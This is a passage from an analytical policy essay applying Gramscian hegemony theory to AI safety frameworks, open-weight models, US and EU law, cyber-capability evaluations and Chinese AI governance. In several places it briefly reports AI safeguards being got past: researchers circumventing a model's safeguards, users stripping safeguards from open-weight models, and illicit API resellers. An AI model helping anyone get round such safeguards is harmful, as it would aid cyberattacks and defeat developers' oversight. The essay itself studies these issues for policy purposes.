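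The pressure did not stop the spread of safety frameworks. After the December order, New York completed its law, Illinois passed a stricter one and California added rules on outside assessment. These states kept the norm when dropping it would have been easier, which counts as consent under the test used for the health ministry. But the test was mild, because a funding threat that Washington has not carried out does a state little harm, and state politicians often enjoy defending their powers against a president.

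The developers did not respond as a group either. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws so that Congress could later adopt the result as the national rule. His plan is close to a method for turning a company practice into a general one. In August, Anthropic still opposed overriding state laws unless an equally strong federal law replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with its own draft bill.

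### Domination or a divided bloc

On one reading, the June order showed that domination had always stood behind consent, as the British navy did in Cox's account of the age of free trade. Europeans could use American models on reasonable terms only while Washington allowed it, and when it withdrew permission they had no warning and no way to appeal. If this reading is right, the American state is the dominant power, and the developers lead only where it lets them. They should not then be called hegemonic, no matter how many legislatures copy their documents.

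This reading works better for foreign users than for safety norms. But most of Fable's users could switch to another model during the 18 days, so they did not depend on it in the way domination requires. Anthropic had tested its model, added safeguards and decided to release it, much as a safety framework provides. The government overrode that decision; it did not force a reluctant company to follow the norms.

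The other reading starts from the choice of Anthropic as the target. Its norms had spread further than any other developer's, yet its quarrel with the government over military uses had led Trump to bar its models from federal work. Of the ties that make a historic bloc, Anthropic and the government had only some joint institutions and a shared belief that such models are dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had helped convince officials that the models were dangerous, but it had not convinced them that it should decide what to do about the danger.

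Anthropic promised the government early access, joint research and computing power while the government held a licence requirement over it, so these ties are poor evidence of a willing alliance. A Gramscian could answer that allies quarrel, and that this quarrel left the two closer, because such ties hold a bloc together. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and AI companies can strengthen and weaken each other at the same time. The record since June fits that description. The shutdown weakened Anthropic, its promises strengthened the government, and the private preview of the testing framework favoured the large developers.

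The government's motives are also unclear. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was punishing Anthropic or extremely worried about national security. OpenAI received a similar request two weeks later, so a grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it because Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but it supports a narrower claim about the developers. They may be hegemonic among the legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels who accepted their approach as reasonable, but they do not lead the federal executive. For 18 days the executive took from Anthropic the decision to release a model, the power that a leading group is supposed to protect above all. The June settlement returned that decision to Anthropic with conditions. A permanent federal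 power to block releases, used against several developers, would greatly weaken even this narrower claim.

The government could do this only because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the models off. A similar letter to the developer of Kimi K2.7 would not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded. In August, Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary tests for now.

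## Open-weight models and the loss of control over compliance

When researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new filter and placed it between the model and every user. Anthropic could do this because it still controlled access to the model. Safety frameworks, and the laws modelled on them, are written on the assumption that developers keep this control, but a developer gives it up by publishing a model's weights.

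Open-weight models also supply the alternative that the consent test needs, because users and governments can now get capable models without the safety norms.

### What the developer can still do

A safety framework assumes that after release the developer can refuse a user, monitor how people use the model, update its safeguards and withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), names the same four controls and concludes that open release removes them permanently. A developer that also offers an open-weight model through its own service keeps these controls only within that service.

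| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model on the developer's own service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a user | Yes | Yes, but the user can download the model instead | No |
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes, on that service | No |
| Update safeguards | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, on that service | Only if whoever runs the copy installs the update |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | The developer can close the service | No |

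Once a developer releases a model's weights, control over compliance passes to whoever runs a copy. A company that hosts open-weight models could monitor its paying customers and ban dangerous ones, but the laws of California and New York regulate only developers. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model. Even when left in place, the safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of hacking ability in two leading Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

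Until it publishes the weights, the developer has full control: it can choose the training data, test the model and decide not to release it. The if-then rule still works, but the developer gets only one chance to apply it. Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 despite its doubts about weapons risks because it could add filters and strengthen them later. A developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model has to resolve them before publishing or keep the weights private. If someone later elicits stronger capabilities than the tests did, the developer can no longer apply the safeguards the rule requires. A framework, if followed seriously, therefore requires more of an open-weight developer than of a closed one.

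California's SB 53 has a related gap. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the law requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. It also counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident if death or injury follows. But when a developer publishes its weights, everyone is authorised to access them, so the same injury would have to qualify as an incident on some other ground.

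Users gain much of the control that developers lose. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them because no provider can change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The order that shut down Fable would not have interrupted a European ministry's use of a downloaded model in June.

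### How far behind, and how widely used

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability, finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, and counts the days since. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

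Other measures give a longer gap, especially for hacking. Mozilla reports an average of about four months on a general index from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can handle. AISI compared models' success rates on 70 short hacking tasks and their progress through simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber ability to rank GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

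| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General ability, average on Epoch's index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed, from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cyber ability, on Epoch's index | 6 to 7 months |

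It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. All of these measures use released models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones.

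Even if the gap stays steady, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its capabilities by only a few months. Claude Fable 5 already had Ergo's score when it was released on 9 June, and three days later the US government treated Fable as a controlled export. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable on this index in November, and on 1 December Amazon published the weights of a model that equals Fable. However, the index measures general ability, and the government was worried about hacking, where open-weight models are further behind.

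Open-weight models are also cheaper. On the hacking tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The two models performed about equally well overall. The gap was larger between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $12.50 against $0.28. These estimates use the developers' list prices, and Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised some of its prices two- to fivefold in August. Even at five times the July figure, V4-Pro would cost $1.40 per task, far less than Opus 4.5.

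The best public data on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. The data cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's users are also probably more willing than most to switch models for a lower price.

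Mozilla's survey of software developers found less of a shift: 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes more to the tools used to run the models than to the models themselves. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so reporting that gap goes against its interest. Closed models were ahead only in South America and in Western Europe, which has the strictest rules for developers.

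### What attackers have done with them

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One such program was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. The agency added that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and the software gave a typical attacker no new capability.

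The resellers in that explanation sell illicit access to models through the developers' own services. Developers of closed models therefore lose control of some users too, although they can still find and shut down a reseller's account. The agency did not say how many attacks used each route, so its report doesn't establish how much of the rise would have happened without open-weight models.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested what an attacker could do with Kimi K3. In one test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate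 way in, so success there shows a danger only to small, poorly defended organisations.

The other test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for about half the flaws. In an earlier independent evaluation that Lawfare describes, Kimi 2.5 similarly competed well on structured tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

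These scores overstate how much more useful closed models are to an attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, which ordinary users cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may get more help from a less capable open-weight model.

### Which developers the law covers

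The EU's and California's rules leave different gaps because they use different tests. The EU's duties start at 10²⁵ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ and requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Suppose a developer with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's, so the EU's duties apply and SB 53's do not. If its next model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California will require the company to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The company still won't need a framework, because its revenue is too low.

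| Operations used in training | Developer's revenue | EU safety duties | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $200 million | None, unless the AI Office designates the model | None |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | Yes | None |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes | Incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no framework |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | Yes | All duties, including a framework |

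Neither threshold depends on whether the weights are open, but a compute threshold is a poor fit for some open-weight developers. Compute is a useful proxy for danger only if dangerous models need a lot of it. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, says that Chinese laboratories have shown they can build nearly frontier-level open models for a fraction of what American companies spend on computing. As methods improve, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but SB 53 includes no such power.

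Another weakness of a revenue test is that a company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from the model, however many people use it. California's test spares small firms paperwork, which is a sensible aim, but the harm a downloaded model can do does not depend on what its developer earns.

The EU also gives open-source models a partial exemption. Their developers can skip some of the documentation that others must give regulators and business customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model qualifies only if its weights are downloadable and its licence lets people freely use, change and share it. According to CEPS, the exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Developers of open models in that category then have, on paper, the same full set of duties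 as developers of closed ones.

Enforcing those duties against a foreign developer is much harder. The Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but the representative has no control over copies that other people hold. Regulators ran into this problem with DeepSeek, which faced investigations in 13 jurisdictions after its launch in January 2025. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but the ban stopped only the service that DeepSeek ran itself, and Italians could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face.

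CEPS therefore wants the EU to regulate the platforms that distribute the files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A platform could, for example, refuse to list a model above the threshold until its developer had published a framework. This would probably work for companies and public bodies, which tend to use well-known sites and avoid software they are not supposed to have. It would do much less to stop criminals, because the files also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks, as CEPS notes. Both platforms are based in the United States, so Europe would again depend on American companies to apply its rules.

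### The steps that fail

Levy and Egan counted control of technology that a government needs among the sources of a company's power. Open-weight models undermine this source first. Frontier developers still have exclusive control of their newest models' capabilities, but they lose it for each model within a few months, when an open-weight competitor catches up.

Anyone who has downloaded a model that meets their needs no longer depends on its developer. The June order could hurt Anthropic's foreign customers because they reached Fable through Anthropic. Users of a downloaded model need electricity and computers, but their access doesn't depend on the developer's permission or safety policy.

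The third failure is in the ability to punish. The British navy in Cox's account could make a peripheral country obey the rules of the market, and the Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off a model. Washington has spent months looking for a comparable way to act against Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that draws on Axios, reports that officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to deal with them. Officials were also considering limits on government purchases and security warnings. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late August the White House was still weighing a ban despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies.

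In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated banning Chinese open-weight models and decided against it, and by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying American models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have since discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash reveal which Chinese models they use.

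These measures all apply to law-abiding American customers. They could shrink the US market for Chinese models, which would matter to Moonshot or DeepSeek, but they would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Governments can still punish a developer with offices and customers in their territory. If Amazon had broken California's law by releasing Ergo, the Attorney General could fine Amazon, but Ergo's weights would stay public.

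Open-weight models mostly weaken domination, the developers' power to enforce compliance. A norm that people really accept should survive without enforcement, but whether developers' safety norms have done so is a harder question for the theory.

### Who keeps the norms when they can leave

Many users have moved to models whose developers have not published a safety framework. Twelve companies have published one, and none of them is Chinese, although some Chinese developers have made other kinds of safety commitments. The seven Chinese models in OpenRouter's August top ten therefore all came from developers without a published framework. Their users could have chosen a model from one of the twelve companies, usually at a higher price.

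This looks like the health ministry that switches supplier without asking about safety tests. But individual purchases are poor evidence of what people think the rules should be, because a safety framework mostly protects people other than the customer. A programmer who uses DeepSeek to fix a website takes no personal risk from the model's ability to help a hacker elsewhere. Similarly, many people who support limits on car exhaust would still buy the cheaper, dirtier car if the law allowed it, because the exhaust mostly harms others, which is also why they want the law.

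They are better evidence of how little the norm influences the market. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult to use, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. The list of answers did not include catastrophic misuse or a missing safety framework. Customers check models before relying on them, but mainly for risks to themselves. If the norm survives among users, it will be because laws or large buyers require it.

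States are a better test because they are responsible for the people whom a dangerous model might hurt. The federal government applied its new testing scheme to closed models and exempted open ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models may later need review if their capabilities jump.

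If safety were the only concern, one would expect the opposite, because testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, whose mistakes nobody can correct afterwards. The government seems to have given up the norm where keeping it would have slowed American developers in a market that Chinese ones were winning. However, the decision is defensible, because in August the best open-weight models were well behind on hacking, and a scheme for the most dangerous models could leave them out on that ground alone. The test of the two explanations will be whether officials extend the scheme once an open-weight model reaches the level that alarmed them in June.

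The EU has kept the norm in law. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the EU has not repealed that limit to help European open-weight developers such as Mistral. But Europe gives up little until the AI Office enforces the limit, so action against a popular open-weight model that European companies were already using would be stronger evidence of consent.

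Governments have also continued to test models whose developers they do not control. AISI and its American counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not blocked offensive hacking. Moonshot then published the weights. The two governments had followed the part of the norm that calls for testing dangerous capabilities, but the result did not affect the release.

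Once weights are public, anyone can run such tests and publish the results without the developer's cooperation. Open release therefore weakens the developer's control but makes independent checking easier. A state that cared about safety but distrusted company-written frameworks might prefer that tradeoff for all but the most dangerous models.

In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised if-then commitments and also called "responsible openness" essential. A government can accept the developers' account of the danger and still want models that the developers cannot switch off.

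### Why the closed developers may still lead

A defender of the theory can answer that open-weight models matter less than they seem, because the most capable models remain closed. On 1 September the top four models on the index Mozilla uses were closed and the next four were open. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models have a larger lead in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the one in the Kimi K3 test and, unlike it, no deliberate way in.

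This lead preserves much of the developers' influence, because governments worried about the next dangerous capability have to talk to the companies that will have it first. The lead also gives defenders time to repair their systems before the same capability becomes freely available, which AISI considers one of the main reasons to measure the gap. But only those with early access can use that time. CEPS points out that early access to Anthropic's Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking to join.

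While closed models keep a lead over open-weight ones, developers can use safety frameworks to manage the newest dangers, but they steadily lose control over earlier ones. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold depends on whether a model can help a person with basic training make a weapon, not on whether better models exist. If a capability was dangerous enough to need strict safeguards in a closed model, it remains dangerous when an open-weight model acquires it six months later, unless society has found another protection by then.

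The defender can also point to chips and hosting. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and 27% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure costs as an obstacle, more than named any other. Many customers therefore rent access from specialist companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March. A government that wanted to restore some control could require a few such hosts to monitor users and refuse some of them.

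SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, but the laws passed so far do not include them. Chip and hosting companies also have different interests from closed developers, because they earn money when more people run more models, whoever made them. Nvidia has its own safety framework but still fought a ban on Chinese open models. Hardware is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on one server, which a criminal group or a small state can afford, scores only ten points below the overall leader. The best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below.

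Distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's replies, may tie the followers more closely to the leaders. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that others were trying to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale by sending large volumes of requests to extract the models' reasoning and abilities.

Anthropic's report doesn't show how much the followers depend on distillation. The company responded to distillation by making Claude's reasoning harder to extract, partly by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. If distillation is the main reason open-weight models keep up, the gap should widen over the coming months. The gap was about three months in early December, but Moonshot had probably finished most of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before Anthropic's changes took effect.

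Distillation might carry some restraint from one model to the next. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far on hacking. This would make sense if a follower learns mostly from the answers a leader's public service gives, since closed models refuse many hacking requests. In that case, the filters on American models would also be slowing the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But this is technical dependence rather than leadership by consent, because a company that copies a rival's abilities against the rival's wishes has not accepted the rival's rules.

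Finally, open-weight developers may adopt the norms without anyone forcing them. This part of the reply matters most for the theory because it directly concerns consent. CEPS considers voluntary adoption plausible, since a developer may want a good reputation and access to the European market. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have already done so, publishing both safety frameworks and open-weight models. OpenAI showed how a framework can work with open weights. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested a version altered as a capable attacker might alter it, and judged that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold.

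That adapts the norm to models that nobody can recall, and any open-weight developer could copy it. It costs money and can delay a release, so adopting it without a legal duty would be good evidence of consent. But most of the open-weight models in use in August did not come from the American companies that have frameworks. How far the norm spreads now depends largely on what Chinese developers and their government choose to do.

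## China: adoption, rivalry or a separate order

No leading Chinese developer has published a safety framework like those Anthropic and OpenAI use. Many have signed looser pledges, and a Shanghai laboratory has written a framework for other companies to adopt. The Chinese state was regulating AI before the first company framework existed, mostly because it worried about what people see and say online.

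### What companies and regulators have adopted

| Date | Text | Who is behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding |
| September 2024, revised September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, a national standards committee, and the state's computer emergency team | Guidance |
| December 2024, revised July 2025 | AI Safety Commitments | 17 companies, later joined by five more | Voluntary |
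| April 2025 | Basic security requirements for generative AI | National standard | Recommended |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A model for developers |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | Binding, but general |

The companies made their commitments through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance were among the first seventeen to do so. According to Zhang and colleagues, they promised to assess models before releasing them, to keep testing them afterwards, and to fix weaknesses promptly. The 2025 version added a promise to look harder at misuse "in frontier fields". These promises are sensible, but unlike a safety framework, they don't name a dangerous capability or say what a company will do if it finds one.

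In Zhu's September 2026 count, none of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had a framework, although Zhipu and MiniMax had promised at Seoul to write one. These five companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which also publish weights, each had one. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. It may take these dangers seriously, but outsiders can't tell what it would do about a bad result.

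Chinese law is stricter than American state law about releasing AI models. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release, whereas California lets the developer decide whether to release. But the Chinese assessment is mainly about whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and works reliably. The 2025 national standard turns these goals into tests for 31 categories of risk, none of which is specifically about weapons, so a model could pass and still give a novice dangerous help with a virus.

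Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously in their guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and misuse of open-source models. In February 2025, a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The amended Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen risk prevention, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the law sets no detailed duties for companies.

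Regulators have kept adding rules in 2026, mostly on other subjects. In April, ten agencies issued measures on ethics review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao describes further developments in July concerning AI agents and systems that imitate people. She says they are meant to stop AI from harming, deceiving or exploiting its users.

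### The Shanghai framework and Anthropic's

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, wrote the Chinese text closest to a Western safety framework. It sorts risks into three tiers, separated by a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks unacceptable risk. The table compares its treatment of biological weapons with that in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version in force when Anthropic applied its weapons rule in May 2025.

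| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | The model lowers barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents |
| Tests | Trials of how much the model helps novices, and question sets such as LAB-Bench | Question sets such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio |
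| Duty | Add stronger safeguards before release | Add protection and oversight near the yellow line, and possibly restrict development or release past the red one |
| Who has to follow it | Anthropic, by its own promise | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it |

The two texts share the if-then rule and one of the tests. Anthropic's evidence was better suited to its threshold, because a trial with novices comes closer than question sets to measuring what a model adds to people's abilities. The texts differ more in the duties they create. Anthropic had to apply its own rule to a product it wanted to sell, while the Shanghai laboratory cannot make Moonshot or DeepSeek comply. The Chinese text does provide for halting development, a commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but such a rule is easier to write for other developers' models.

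### Imitation, shared science or domestic need

Domestic need best explains the binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traced China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to the Communist Party's long-standing concerns about online content. An earlier paper in the series (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) dates the algorithm rules to 2021 and the synthetic media rules to 2022. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at Chinese platform companies helped to shape them. The Interim Measures followed in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first safety framework, so Chinese regulators cannot have taken their approach from it.

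The emergency planning also has Chinese roots. Since the early 2000s China has used one system for disasters of all kinds, and its emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260 applied the same four phases to generative AI in guidelines it issued in September 2025.

Shared science explains some of the similarity between the voluntary texts. A pathogen is as dangerous in China as in the United States, and anyone can use a public test. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without training could get complete attack code from a model. An evaluator could develop that concern without reading any company's framework, but the institute's report refers to frameworks from the EU, Britain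 and major AI developers.

However, science does not explain the form of the Shanghai document. Researchers who agree that a model might help someone make a weapon could recommend licensing, state testing or a ban. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia instead recommended that developers adopt a document with capability thresholds and prearranged safeguards, most likely in imitation of Anthropic, which had introduced one nearly two years earlier.

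Zhang and colleagues are themselves part of this exchange. They wrote from universities in China, Britain and the United States, and two of them, Kodama and Chen, also wrote the guide to frontier regulation for company staff. They describe countries as reaching similar conclusions independently. That is plausible for the emergency plans but much less so for the thresholds, because people like them have been recommending those across borders.

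### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's international proposals deal mostly with who gets AI and who governs it. In 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respecting each country's sovereignty and treating AI as a public good. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new intergovernmental body in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

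SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37 members by early August:

- **Asia, including Russia (16):** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam
- **Africa (13):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia
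- **Latin America and the Caribbean (5):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Serbia and Georgia

No G7 or EU country has joined, and neither has India. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the total in November at 38 and reports that China was the first member to approve the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

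A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. In August it had not settled its leadership. Its priorities are to train people, widen access to AI, match countries that need technology with those that supply it, and support the UN, although Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The founding agreement also promises safe and trustworthy AI, but SESEC's account of it includes no thresholds, required tests or duties for developers.

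Several features of WAICO match Cox's description of a hegemonic institution. China, the leading state, started and hosts it, and the training places could bring talented people from poorer countries into contact with Chinese methods. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. So far WAICO has no safety standard for them to adopt.

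At the organization's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of companies" or by a handful of countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government left out of the talks on the EU Code and SB 53 could agree with that and join without having a view on capability thresholds.

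### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on technology that Chinese companies had been giving away. Its notice (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports, 23 of them related to AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

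The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The weights of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 are public, so technology disclosed with them should fall outside the controls. The exemption would not cover a model that Moonshot has not yet published if it contains listed technology, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

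Companies must meanwhile register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including licensing them for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. Both companies' models were already available abroad, so the registrations mattered mainly as a sign that Beijing would let open releases continue.

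The American order of June treated foreigners' remote use of a closed model as an export. The Chinese draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, only the transfer of the technology itself. With open-weight models, a government can still act at the point of transfer, but it is too late once the weights are published.

The draft is not necessarily a safety rule. The commerce ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But the main details a company has to register are the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price, which include no test results. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work among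 the prohibited AI technologies, and banning their export protects state secrets.

In July officials had discussed broader restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that would limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is milder, perhaps because cheap models have won Chinese companies so many customers abroad. But it would give the state some control over releases, which it could later use more strictly, for safety or any other purpose.

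### A passive revolution?

Cox's passive revolution describes the Shanghai framework fairly well. Specialists adopted an idea developed abroad, no popular movement demanded it, and existing leaders lost no power. The industry commitments also fit, though less closely, since a state-backed alliance organised them and companies did not share their test results.

Passive revolution describes the rest of the Chinese record badly. The binding rules came from Chinese politics, and the government has not imported the central requirement that each developer publish and follow a framework. China is also a poor example of a periphery, since it has its own leading developers and exports their models. Until a major company uses the Shanghai framework, China has imported only a proposal, and a passive revolution requires more than that.

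### A counter-hegemony?

The case for calling China's position counter-hegemonic rests on WAICO and a real difference of ideas. Ramich and colleagues contrast China's "multilateral" approach, in which states decide, with the Western "multistakeholder" one, in which companies and civil groups take part. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China presented its cheap open models at the UN talks in July as a public good that could narrow inequality, while the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. A commentary, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, reports China's complaint that American export controls are meant to preserve "technological hegemony", which in Cox's vocabulary would be a complaint about domination.

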